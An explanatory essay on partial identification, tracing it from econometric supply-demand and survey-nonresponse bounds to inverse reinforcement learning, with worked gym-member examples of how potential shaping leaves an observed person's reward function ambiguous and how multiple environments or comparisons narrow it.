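# Partial identification as a permanent source of ambiguity about human objectives

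## What does it mean for a quantity to be partially identified?

Partial identification is a concept from econometrics, the branch of economics concerned with what data can establish. A quantity is partially identified when the data rule out some of its possible values but would leave more than one even if researchers could collect unlimited data of the same kind. The data therefore support only a range of values. Unlike a pollster's margin of error, this range would not shrink with a larger sample.

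The problem arises wherever someone tries to infer something unobservable from its effects. For example, observers can see what people do but not what they want, and quite different wants, combined with different beliefs and habits of reasoning, can lead to the same actions. Economists encountered this problem when they tried to estimate preferences from choices, and computer scientists encountered it again when they tried to build machines that infer a person's goals from their behavior.

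### Sampling error and identification

Sampling error comes from chance in which cases are sampled, and it shrinks as the sample grows. An identification problem is the ignorance that would remain even with an unlimited sample. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, separated the two by splitting inference into steps, first from the observations to the probability distribution that generates them, and then from that distribution to the behaviour behind it. Nobody knows the distribution exactly, since it is "the limit approachable but not attainable by extended observation". Koopmans assumed it was known so that he could ask what would still be unknown about the behaviour.

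The leading example was a market for a single good. Each period economists record a price p and a quantity q, both measured here from their averages. Demand falls with price, supply rises with it, and both lines shift at random from one period to the next:

demand: q + αp = u, with α > 0
supply: q + γp = v, with γ < 0

The shifts u and v are unobserved and average zero. Suppose the true values are α = 1 and γ = −1, so that demand is q + p = u and supply is q − p = v. Koopmans imagined a prankster who knows the true equations, adds two-thirds of the demand equation to one-third of the supply equation, and presents the result, q + p/3 = (2u + v)/3, as the demand equation. The prankster then adds two-fifths of demand to three-fifths of supply to make a false supply equation, q − p/5 = (2u + 3v)/5. Every price and quantity that satisfies the true pair also satisfies the false pair. The false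 equations also have the right signs on price, and their shifts still average zero, so data from more market days could not show that they are false.

The true and false equations fit the recorded data equally well, but they predict different effects when somebody intervenes. A tax of one unit on sellers cuts sales by half a unit under the true equations, but by only an eighth of a unit under the false ones.

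Suppose we also know that rainfall affects supply but does not enter the demand equation. Any mixture of the two equations that includes supply would then contain rainfall, so it could not be mistaken for the demand equation, and we can recover the true demand line. We still cannot recover the supply line, because a mixture of the two equations still looks like a supply equation with rainfall in it. In *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, Manski (2022) draws the general lesson that more data of the same kind cannot solve an identification problem, and only stronger assumptions or a different kind of data can reduce it.

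### The identified set

Some notation makes this exact. Let θ be the unknown quantity. Let a hypothesis h be a complete account of how the data arise, including a value θ(h) for the unknown, and let H be the collection of hypotheses that the researcher's assumptions allow. Each h implies a probability distribution P_h of everything that anyone can observe. Two hypotheses h and h′ are observationally equivalent when P_h = P_h′. If the true distribution of the observable data is P, the identified set is

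Θ(P) = { θ(h) : h is in H and P_h = P }.

The identified set contains every value of θ that remains possible under the assumptions once the distribution of the data is known exactly. If it contains one value, θ is point identified. If it contains several but excludes some, θ is partially identified. If it contains every value that was possible at the start, the data provide no information about θ. This is the case for the two slopes in Koopmans's market, since any falling demand line and any rising supply line will fit the data.

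The identified set depends on H as much as on P. It also depends on what counts as observable, which Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, treats as part of the definition. Identification always starts from something the researcher takes to be knowable, and starting from more information can make it possible to distinguish more hypotheses. It is often easy to find a range that must contain the true value but hard to show that every value in the range is possible. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, calls such a range an outer region and uses "sharp identification region" only for the identified set itself.

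### A survey with missing answers

Suppose a city wants to know what share of its residents want a night bus. It writes to a random sample. Of those it writes to, 70% answer, and 60% of the people who answer say yes. Let x be the unknown share of the silent 30% who want the bus. Then

share who want it = 0.60 × 0.70 + x × 0.30 = 0.42 + 0.30x.

Since x can be anything from 0 to 1, the share lies between 0.42 and 0.72. Every value in between is also possible. A share of 0.50, for example, would require x to be about 0.27, which is consistent with the recorded answers. The interval is therefore the identified set, not just an outer region. Its width equals the proportion of people who did not answer, a result that Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, derives for missing data in general.

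Sampling error adds to this uncertainty. If the city writes to 1,000 people, each end of the interval is uncertain by about three percentage points. If it writes to a million, that falls to about a tenth of a point. The interval is still 30 points wide, because the same share of people don't reply. Surveyors can narrow it by knocking on the doors of people who didn't reply. If they reach half of this group and find that a third of the people they reach want the bus, the interval narrows to between 0.47 and 0.62.

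This range includes 0.5, so the city cannot tell whether a majority wants the bus. But a range can still be enough to answer some questions. If 80% of the answers had been yes, the range would have been 0.56 to 0.86, and the city would have known, despite the missing replies, that a majority wanted the bus.

How much the city can learn also depends on which feature of the population it asks about. If the form had asked how much residents would pay per month, with no ceiling on the answer, the average would have no upper bound, since a few silent residents might name enormous sums. The median would still have to lie between roughly the 29th and 71st percentiles of the answers received, by Molinari's formula for quantiles, however extreme the missing answers were.

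### Assumptions and credibility

The city can narrow the range by assuming something about the people who stayed silent.

| Assumption about the silent 30% | Possible x | Share who want the bus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0.42 to 0.72 |
| No keener than those who answered | 0 to 0.6 | 0.42 to 0.60 |
| Within 20 points of those who answered | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| Just like those who answered | 0.6 | 0.60 |

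Statisticians call the assumption in the last row "missing at random". It is a common way of dealing with gaps in data, and it gives a single number. But the answers on file could never contradict it, because it concerns only the people who didn't answer. It is also not very plausible here, because residents who want a night bus have more reason to return the form. It is more plausible to assume that residents who didn't reply are no keener on the bus than those who did, and this leaves a range 18 points wide.

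Other assumptions can be shown false by the data. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose patients have survival rates known only to lie between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If the three groups of patients share one survival rate, it must lie in all three intervals, and so between 0.5 and 0.6. The narrowest interval has no effect on this result, while the widest sets its lower end. If the intervals had not overlapped, the assumption of a common rate would have been false.

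Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, named the trade-off the law of decreasing credibility: the more a researcher assumes to reach a conclusion, the less believable that conclusion becomes. This is close to a theorem when one assumption implies another, because the stronger assumption cannot be more probable than the weaker one. For example, "just like those who answered" cannot be more probable than "no keener than those who answered". When neither assumption implies the other, as with the two middle rows of the table, the law does not rank them, and somebody has to judge which is more credible. The law also provides no measure of credibility, which Manski treats as a matter of degree and does not try to define.

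Not everyone accepts this tradeoff. The statistician William Cochran, who helped propose a worst-case treatment of survey non-response in 1954, later decided that the resulting figures were too large to be useful. Many economists still think a study should produce a single number. This objection has some merit, since a city council must decide whether to run the bus. But the council can still act when the range is wide, and it can use the range to see how much of its decision rests on the survey and how much on a guess about the people who did not respond.

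### From Frisch to Manski

Partial identification was in use before it had a name. In 1934 the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch studied the slope of a line fitted to data in which the explanatory variable contains measurement error. This error makes the fitted line too flat, while fitting the line with the two variables exchanged makes it too steep, so the true slope lies between the two. Lewbel reports that Tamer (2010), in *Partial Identification in Econometrics*, credits Frisch with the first example of an identified set, although Molinari also lists a 1921 paper by Corrado Gini among the forerunners. In 1944 Jacob Marschak and William Andrews came closer to the study of human choice by using the assumption that firms optimise to put bounds on production functions, the formulas that link a firm's inputs to its output.

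Koopmans then supplied the vocabulary. A year later, in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, Koopmans and Reiersol (1950) accepted identification as part of specifying a model, but warned researchers not to choose a model because it would identify the quantity they cared about. For several decades, most researchers nevertheless treated identification as all or nothing and looked for assumptions strong enough to identify a single value. Meanwhile, sociologists, epidemiologists and probability theorists worked on bounds, mostly without building on one another's work.

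Manski developed partial identification into a general approach from 1989 onwards, beginning with a problem much like the night bus. Researchers interview homeless people and return six months later to find out who has a home, but they can locate only some of them. Manski first asked what can be learned from the data with no assumption about the others, then what each added assumption contributes. The phrase "partial identification" came into common use in the early 2000s. The approach is now mainstream in econometrics, though Manski says it remains at the fringe of statistics, epidemiology and computer science.

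### Choices over time

Most evidence about what people want comes from their decisions, which is less direct than asking them in a survey. Earlier decisions also help shape the circumstances of later ones. Economists and computer scientists both model such behaviour as a Markov decision process, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) uses to compare the two fields.

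Suppose a driver has an ageing car that is in one of two states s each month, sound or worn. Each month the driver takes one of two actions a, either paying for a service or driving on. Transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) give the chance that the car will be in state s′ next month, given its current state and the driver's action. The reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state and represents what the driver wants, here some balance of money, convenience and safety. A discount factor β between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count. With β = 0.9, a reward a month away counts for nine-tenths of the same reward today, and a reward a year away for a little over a quarter. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Of these, the policy is the one an observer can learn by watching.

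The long-run worth of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of wherever it leads:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over next month's states and V(s′) is the value of being in state s′ and choosing well from then on. A perfectly rational driver takes the action with the highest Q every time. Real people are less regular, so both fields often assume noisy rationality instead, in the form known as softmax:

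π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ),

where the sum runs over the available actions, σ sets the amount of noise, and V now allows for noise in later choices as well. If servicing the car is worth one unit more than driving on and σ = 1, the driver services it 73% of the time. At σ = 0.5 the figure is 88%. As σ falls towards zero the driver becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows the choice approaches a coin toss.

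Perfect rationality and softmax are both behavioural models, or assumptions about how rewards and beliefs produce choices. Rawat and Rust show that the softmax formula can be derived in two ways, with the same choice probabilities. Econometricians assume that the driver always chooses the best action but responds to passing circumstances that the observer cannot see, while computer scientists assume that the driver places some value on randomness itself.

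Reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a good policy for a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Rawat and Rust trace to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The driver's policy consists of two probabilities, that of a service when the car is sound and that of a service when it is worn. These depend on four rewards, four probabilities that describe the driver's beliefs about how cars wear out, and one discount factor. Even with σ fixed, an observer would have to recover nine unknowns from two probabilities. An observer who assumes that the driver's beliefs are accurate, and who somehow knows the discount factor, still has to recover four rewards from the same two probabilities. Some of the remaining freedom is harmless, as when potential shaping moves reward between moments without changing what is optimal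 in the given environment. Rawat and Rust conclude that, without further restrictions, behaviour only partially identifies the combination of rewards, beliefs and discounting.

### Ambiguity

An identified set assigns no probabilities to the values in it. The survey shows that between 42% and 72% of residents want the night bus, but it gives no reason to think 50% is more likely than 70%. If an official picks a resident at random and bets that the person wants the bus, the chance of winning is known only to lie between 0.42 and 0.72. Each value in that interval gives a different probability distribution, and the official has no grounds for choosing one of them. This kind of uncertainty is called ambiguity, and it is represented by the whole set of distributions. The lowest and highest probabilities of a yes in that set, 0.42 and 0.72, are called the lower and upper probabilities.

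The official could get a single number by treating every value of x as equally likely, which gives a chance of 0.57. A colleague who expects only a fifth of the silent residents to want the bus would say 0.48. Both guesses are reasonable, and further replies to the same mailing would not show which is better. Whether other evidence would, and how to choose sensibly until then, depends on how one learns and decides with a set of distributions instead of one.

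An agent that watches people in order to serve them faces the same problem as the official, except that it is trying to learn their reward function rather than their opinions about a bus. It can reduce sampling error by watching for longer, and in the limit it would know their policy exactly, including the true probability of every action in every state. How many reward functions would still be consistent with that policy?

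## Which rewards fit the same rational behaviour?

Suppose an observer knows the behavioural model, the person's beliefs about the consequences of each action, the discount factor β, and the exact policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that long observation can reveal the policy, provided that every action keeps recurring in every state. For this observer, any remaining doubt about the reward function is an identification problem.

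Ng and Russell acknowledged this problem for a perfectly rational person in their 2000 paper. In an extreme case, every action in every state has a reward of zero. No action is then better than any other, so every policy is optimal, including the one the person follows. The same is true of any other constant reward.

An observer could fairly dismiss the zero reward because it fits any behaviour and so doesn't explain the behaviour observed. Ng and Russell instead chose, among the rewards that make the observed policy optimal, the one under which that policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule selects a usable member of the identified set, which researchers in this field often call the feasible reward set, but it adds no evidence about which member is true. Many of the other members are also nontrivial.

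### Potential shaping

Let h be any function that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s).

At each step the person now loses h for their current state and gains the discounted average of h over the possible next states. This is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999.

This change to the reward does not affect behaviour. Along a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the first step adds βh(s₁) − h(s₀) to the total. The second step, discounted once, adds β²h(s₂) − βh(s₁). The two terms in h(s₁) cancel, the terms in h(s₂) cancel at the next step, and discounting shrinks the last remaining term towards zero. The total therefore changes by −h(s₀), which depends on where the person starts and not on what they do afterwards.

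The same thing happens in the formula for the long-run worth of an action. Guess that the value of each state under the new reward is V(s) − h(s). Then

Q_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) [V(s′) − h(s′)]
= r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − h(s)
= Q(s, a) − h(s).

Every action available in state s loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best and its value is V(s) − h(s). This confirms the guess, and because β is below 1, these equations have only one solution.

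Softmax choice works the same way. The numerator of π(a | s) and every term of the denominator gain a factor exp(−h(s)/σ), which cancels. The value of a state under softmax is σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ), a smoothed maximum, and it also falls by h(s).

### A home and a gym

Consider a gym member who is in one of two states, home or gym. At each step she can stay or switch, and both actions always succeed. Her true reward is 1 for staying at the gym and 0 for everything else, and her discount factor β is 0.9. If she is perfectly rational, being at the gym is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. Being at home is worth 9, because she goes to the gym at once and the 10 is discounted by one step.

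Now apply potential shaping with h(gym) = 10 and h(home) = 0.

| State and action | True reward | Q | Shaped reward | Q after shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home, stay | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Home, switch | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Gym, stay | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gym, switch | 0 | 8.1 | −10 | −1.9 |

Under both rewards she goes to the gym and stays there. In each case, going to the gym has a Q value 0.9 higher than staying at home, and staying at the gym has a Q value 1.9 higher than leaving. If she instead follows softmax with σ = 1, the Q values change a little because she now allows for her own later lapses, but she still behaves the same way under both rewards, leaving home 67% of the time and staying at the gym 84% of the time.

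Yet the two rewards describe different people. Under the true reward the woman enjoys being at the gym, while under the shaped reward she gets nothing from being there but loves setting off for it and hates leaving. She is also better off at the gym under the true reward, where the gym is worth 10 and home 9, but better off at home under the shaped reward, where the gym is worth 0 and home is still worth 9. An observer could not find out which reward is right, however long they watched her.

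### Why softmax choice leaves nothing else open

Potential shaping produces many rewards that fit the same policy. Under softmax it produces all of them. Suppose that two rewards r₁ and r₂ lead to the same policy π, and let V₁ and V₂ be the values that go with them. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives one equation for each:

σ log π(a | s) = r₁(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V₁(s′) − V₁(s)
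σ log π(a | s) = r₂(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V₂(s′) − V₂(s)

The left-hand sides are identical, so the right-hand sides are equal. Rearranging them gives

r₂(s, a) = r₁(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s), with h = V₁ − V₂,

which is potential shaping.

Cao and colleagues state that, for any choice of value for each state, exactly one reward function yields both those values and the observed policy. They also note that n states and k actions give nk unknown rewards, while the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. The examples of the driver with the ageing car and the gym member each have four rewards and two observed probabilities, so two numbers stay free. One of these is harmless, since using the same h in every state just adds a constant to all the rewards. For the gym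 member, the other determines whether she likes the gym or likes travelling to it.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits the theorem to the econometricians Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for the econometric version of softmax choice. Cao and colleagues proved it in 2021 for the computer science version. The two versions give the same choice probabilities, so the ambiguity does not depend on which explanation of the randomness is correct. Rawat and Rust describe the two fields' independent origins. In control theory, Rudolf Kalman had asked a version of the question even earlier, in 1964, when he considered whether optimal behaviour reveals the costs that someone is minimising.

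### The policy as its own reward

One reward function in the identified set can be computed directly from the observed policy. If V₂ is zero in every state, the equations above give r₂ = σ log π(a | s), which is the logarithm of the policy when σ = 1. For the gym member, this gives −1.09 for staying at home, −0.41 for leaving home, −0.17 for staying at the gym and −1.86 for leaving it.

Setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its choice probability fits the observed policy. In each state, the exponentials of these rewards are the choice probabilities, which sum to one, and the logarithm of one is zero. Every state therefore has a value of zero, the future adds nothing to any action, and the softmax formula returns the original policy. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, identify this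 reward as the true reward after potential shaping with h equal to the true values V.

Read literally, it describes someone with no foresight, who leaves home 67% of the time because at that moment she likes leaving somewhat more than staying. Any softmax policy can be explained this way, however much planning went into it. Cao and colleagues observe that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning implicitly assume people are this short-sighted. Kang similarly finds that adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to learn the reward and the function h separately, identifies only the log-policy even when training succeeds completely. Recovering the reward from the log-policy requires further conditions, including that actions have deterministic outcomes and that rewards depend only on the state.

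### What the fitting rewards agree on

The log-policy reward can still be used to find the difference in total reward between two policies from the same starting point, because potential shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount, −h(s₀). Suppose the gym member is at the gym and compares staying there for good with going home for good. The totals are 10 and 0 under the true reward, 0 and −10 under the shaped reward, and about −1.7 and −11.7 under the log-policy reward, so the difference is 10 in each case.

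Van der Laan and colleagues prove this in general and use it to estimate such differences from data without determining which reward is true. They can also predict what the person would do if somebody removed one of the options, provided the remaining actions have the same effects as before. These results cover much of what an assistant might want to know, but they hold only for the discount factor and transition probabilities under which the person was acting. In a different environment, rewards that had implied the same predictions so far can imply different ones.

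How much this matters depends on what the observer wants the reward for. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separates imitation from the study of preferences. An engineer who wants a robot to copy an expert does not much care whether the inferred reward is the expert's own, as long as it helps the robot to copy, but someone who wants to know what the expert wants does care. The gym member's assistant could reproduce her habits with either reward in the table, but could not use the two interchangeably to say what she enjoys.

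### Picking one reward

Economists usually settle the free numbers by fixing the reward of one action in each state in advance. Kang calls this the anchor-action assumption and attributes it to Magnac and Thesmar. For example, van der Laan and colleagues say that it may be reasonable to give a reward of zero to an outside option, which means choosing none of the alternatives on offer. Once these rewards are fixed, the policy determines the rest.

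Take the gym member again, with σ = 1, and assume that switching has a reward of zero in both states. The softmax equation for switching then contains only values and observed probabilities:

V(home) = 0.9 V(gym) + 0.41
V(gym) = 0.9 V(home) + 1.86

The constants are the negative logarithms of the switching probabilities. Solving the pair of equations gives values of about 10.9 for home and 11.7 for the gym. Putting these values into the equations for staying gives the true rewards, 0 at home and 1 at the gym.

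The result was correct because the anchor was true. An observer who assumed instead that staying has a reward of zero in both states would find 9 for leaving home and −10 for leaving the gym, which is the shaped reward in the table. The data fit both anchors perfectly. Kang describes the assumption as a normalisation and not a restriction, since it doesn't limit which policies the model can represent. This is fair for behaviour in the same environment. But if somebody reads the numbers as a record of what she enjoys, the anchor is a claim about her that nothing she does could disprove. Van der Laan and colleagues allow a more general anchor, a known average reward in each state, and suggest that researchers could take it from separate data in which rewards are visible.

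Other assumptions can be tested, such as the assumption that rewards depend only on where the member is and not on what she does there. Under this assumption, potential shaping in this environment would have to use the same h in both states, so the reward would be identified up to a constant. Being at the gym next would also be equally attractive wherever she starts, so she should choose it equally often from either place. She chooses it 67% of the time from home and 84% of the time from the gym, so the assumption is false.

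### Perfect choices, noisy choices and comparisons

An observer can learn about a person's reward function by watching them act, or by asking them which of two trajectories (sequences of states and actions) is better. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out what ambiguity would remain with unlimited data from each source. For each source, they group together all the reward functions that would produce the same data. One source is no more ambiguous than another if it distinguishes every pair of reward functions that the other distinguishes.

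A perfectly rational policy leaves more open than a softmax policy does. To construct any reward that fits it, pick a value V(s) for each state and a penalty d(s, a) for each action, zero for the actions the person takes and positive for the ones they avoid, and set

r(s, a) = V(s) − β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − d(s, a).

Each action then has a long-run worth of V(s) − d(s, a), so the person's own actions are best. The choice of V gives the same freedom as potential shaping. The penalties are extra, and they can be any size. (The zero reward does not qualify if the person avoids anything, because Skalse and colleagues assume that someone with several equally good actions sometimes takes each of them.)

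Suppose the gym member also got a reward of 0.8 for staying at home. Staying there for good would be worth 8, less than the 9 she gets by leaving, so a perfectly rational member would behave as before. With the other rewards held fixed, her policy shows only that the reward for staying at home is less than 0.9 a step. It could be 0.8 or minus a million. A softmax member's behaviour would reveal the change, because with σ = 1 the extra 0.8 cuts her chance of leaving home from 67% to 36%.

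Occasional mistakes therefore reveal more about a person's rewards than flawless behaviour does. How often someone makes a mistake depends on how much reward they lose by it, so an observer can infer the size of the loss from the frequency. Skalse and colleagues find the same remaining ambiguity under a second softmax model, in which the person chooses noisily now but plans as if all later choices will be perfect. Inferring rewards this way requires knowing the exact form of the noise, which nobody knows for real people.

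Comparisons can do better still, depending on what people compare. Assume that they choose between two trajectories by softmax, according to total reward.

| Source, with unlimited data | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational policy | Potential shaping, and the size of the penalty on each avoided action |
| Softmax policy | Potential shaping |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with the same h in every starting state |
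| Error-free choices between lotteries over complete trajectories | The same, and the scale of the rewards |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least the scale of the rewards |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Nothing |

The table omits rewards for events that cannot happen or that the person never reaches. Most of these sources provide no information about those rewards. The rewards in the table are also assumed to depend only on the state and the action. If rewards can depend on the next state too, any division of an action's reward among its possible outcomes fits the same policy, as long as the average stays the same.

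One question to the gym member shows how the last row works. She is asked to compare a single step of staying at home with a single step of leaving for the gym, ignoring whatever comes afterwards. Under the true reward both steps are worth 0, so she picks each half the time, whereas under the shaped reward leaving is worth 9 more and she picks it almost every time. Her choices therefore distinguish two rewards that could not be told apart by watching her. Comparing complete trajectories that all begin at home would not help, because potential shaping shifts all their totals by the same −h(home).

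Asking about fragments may not always be the best choice, because it requires a person to judge a step entirely apart from its consequences, which people may be unable to do. Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about data sources: one may look less ambiguous because it rests on less realistic assumptions. At the extreme, asking someone to write down their reward function would leave no ambiguity, but researchers turned to learning rewards because writing them down is so difficult.

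Some ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and colleagues call a source's ambiguity tolerable for a given use of the learned reward when every reward the source leaves open gives the same result. Ambiguity from potential shaping is tolerable for computing the best policy in the original environment. In some environments, the ambiguity left by error-free comparisons of fragments is not, because the comparisons can reveal the order of the rewards without revealing how far apart they are, and the best policy may depend on those distances. When two sources can each distinguish some rewards that the other cannot, combining them leaves less ambiguity than using either alone.

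### When people do not discount exponentially

The analysis so far assumes that a reward t steps away is weighted by β^t. Psychologists have long found that people are better described by hyperbolic discounting, where the weight is 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k. These weights fall steeply at first and then level off, so people can change their minds merely because time has passed.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) extends the analysis to such people. Its main example also involves a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits at the step after that has a reward of 30. With k = 1 the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 and looks worthwhile. Once the person has bought the membership, exercise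 is immediate and the benefits are one step away. The rest of the plan is now worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home looks better. Only exponential discounting rules out such reversals.

"Rational" behaviour can then mean at least three things. A resolute person buys the membership and exercises, sticking to the original plan. A naïve person buys it expecting to exercise, but then goes home instead. A sophisticated person foresees this and never buys it. The observer's behavioural model must now specify which of these the person is, which was unnecessary under exponential discounting because all three would behave identically.

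For softmax versions of the naïve and sophisticated types, Skalse and Abate show that the observer can still pick any number for each state and find a reward that lowers the worth of every action there by that number, leaving behaviour unchanged. But the simple formula for r_h no longer works. The observer has to calculate the new reward backwards from the end of the task, and the result depends on the environment.

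The ambiguity is also more harmful because an assistant may need to avoid copying the way a person discounts. If the gym member regards her impatience as a weakness, a helpful assistant would try to work out what she would do without it. To do this, it would have to take a reward inferred under one discount function and use it with another. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment this can fail whenever the two functions discount the first step by different amounts. For any true reward, there is another that fits the observed behaviour equally well but leads to a different policy under the second function.

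The original home and gym example shows how this happens, even though its discounting is exponential. With h(gym) = −10 and h(home) = 0, the rewards become 0 for staying at home, −9 for leaving home, 2 for staying at the gym and 10 for leaving it. At β = 0.9, a perfectly rational member with these rewards goes to the gym and stays, as before. At β = 0.5, she still goes to the gym under the true reward, but under the new one she stays at home, or leaves the gym if she is already there. The terms in h cancel only when the reward is evaluated with the same discount factor used to construct it.

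Skalse and Abate prove that misleading rewards exist, but they do not prove that a given algorithm would choose one or that the resulting policy would be much worse. Their results cover tasks that must end within a fixed number of steps. For resolute people, they do not determine exactly which rewards fit the same behaviour. They also leave open which of the three types real people most resemble.

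## Can watching people in more situations single out one reward?

Potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged only in the environment whose transition probabilities the formula uses. In a different environment, two rewards that used to fit equally well can lead to different behaviour, and an observer can see which reward the person follows.

Suppose roadworks near the gym member's home turn every journey from home into a circle that ends back at home. Leaving the gym still takes her home, and she knows all this. Under the true reward, staying at the gym for good is worth 10 and going home is worth 0, because she could never get back to the gym, so she stays. Under the shaped reward, she gets a reward of 9 each time she sets off from home, so being at home is now worth 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + …, which is 90. Leaving the gym gives her a reward of −10 and then that 90 one step later, for a total of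 −10 + 0.9 × 90 = 71. Staying at the gym for good is worth 0, so she leaves and then keeps setting off from home forever.

With softmax choice and σ = 1, she would stay at the gym 98% of the time under the true reward and less than 0.1% of the time under the shaped one. Her behaviour at home is even more informative, because both actions there now lead back home and can differ only in their immediate reward. She picks each half the time, so the two rewards are equal. Before the roadworks she left home 67% of the time, so leaving was worth about 0.7 more to her than staying. Since the immediate rewards are equal, all of that 0.7 came from being at the gym one step later, and being at the gym must have been worth about 0.8 more than being at home. An observer could not learn this difference from the old environment, but can now use it to work out all four rewards, up to a constant added to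 each.

### Two environments that differ enough

Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose softmax choosers with the same reward act in two environments that have the same states and actions but different transition probabilities or discount factors. If the environments differ enough, at most one reward function fits both policies, up to an added constant.

A reward that fits both policies must differ from the true one by potential shaping in the first environment, and also by potential shaping in the second. As *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, identification fails when some non-trivial change to the reward counts as shaping in both. In symbols, the condition is that

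w(s) − β₁ Σ p₁(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = v(s) − β₂ Σ p₂(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every s and a

can hold only if at least one of the functions w and v is constant. The gym example passes. The equation for staying at home forces w and v to agree at home. The equation for leaving home then forces w to take the same value at the gym as at home, so w is constant.

This condition is awkward to check by hand in larger problems. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the check into a routine calculation by putting the equations into a matrix and counting its independent columns. With n states, there must be 2n − 1. They generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair passed. Passing may still not be enough in practice. If the roadworks sent her home on only one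 journey in a thousand, the two policies would be almost identical, and small errors in estimating them would become large errors in the reward.

The gym member's two policies supply four probabilities, but only three numbers are unknown once the constant is set aside. Some pairs of policies therefore fit no reward, which is why the claim is "at most one" reward. An observer who sees such a pair learns that one of the assumptions is false.

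### What no change of environment reveals

The condition fails whenever part of the state changes regardless of what the person does. Suppose the gym member gets a bonus on sunny days, wherever she is. She can't change the weather, so the bonus never affects her choices, whether the town is rainy or dry. Rolland and colleagues prove that when the state includes such a variable, which they call exogenous, no number of environments is enough to identify the reward.

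An observer may still be able to predict what she will do. Rolland and colleagues simulated a walker on a grid where the wind blows in random directions. Watching four walkers, each under a different wind pattern, did not identify the reward, and watching more did not narrow it down further. But any reward that fitted all four also produced the right behaviour under new winds. The bonus for sunshine matters only to someone who can change how much sun she gets, such as an employer deciding which town to send her to.

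Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished ambiguity that experiments can remove from ambiguity that they cannot. They studied perfectly rational agents whose reward depends only on the state they reach. Representational ambiguity remains whatever the observer tries. Adding a constant to every reward never changes a rational agent's behaviour, and neither does multiplying every reward by the same positive number, just as it makes no difference whether a shopper thinks in dollars or cents. A reward of zero everywhere is also consistent with any behaviour. Experimental ambiguity, such as that between the two gym rewards, comes from having tried too few environments.

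Amin and Singh consider representational ambiguity superficial. That is fair when the question is what one person will choose. But an assistant that must weigh one person's wants against another's needs a common unit, and it cannot get one by watching each of them separately. (Softmax choice fixes the scale relative to the noise σ, which only helps if σ is the same for everyone.)

### Choosing the environments

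Amin and Singh show that experimenters who can set the transition probabilities freely need few experiments. They first give the agent straight choices between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament, to find the best and the worst. Then they offer gambles. Suppose the gym is the best place for someone, home is the worst, and the experimenter wants to know how much she likes a café. She can either stay at the café or take a gamble that leads to the gym for good with probability p and home for good otherwise. If she switches from the café to the gamble when p passes 0.3, the café is worth 0.3 on a scale where home is 0 and the gym is 1. Each choice halves the range in which the switching point can lie, and one environment can test many states at once. Measuring a thousand states to within a thousandth of the scale would take about 30 environments.

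Amin and Singh call this degree of control unrealistic. When only some environments are available, they recommend greedily picking the one guaranteed to eliminate the most remaining rewards, whatever the agent does. This method needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible plan, but it cannot narrow down the rewards further than observing the agent in every available environment would.

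They tested the idea on mazes of 100 squares in which the experimenter could only add walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the others nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5 on average. A second maze helps because walls change how many steps it takes to reach a square. In one example, an agent walks to square x and passes square y on the way, so we can't tell whether it values y. If walls leave x at least 11 steps away and y within four, and the agent goes to y, then y has value of its own.

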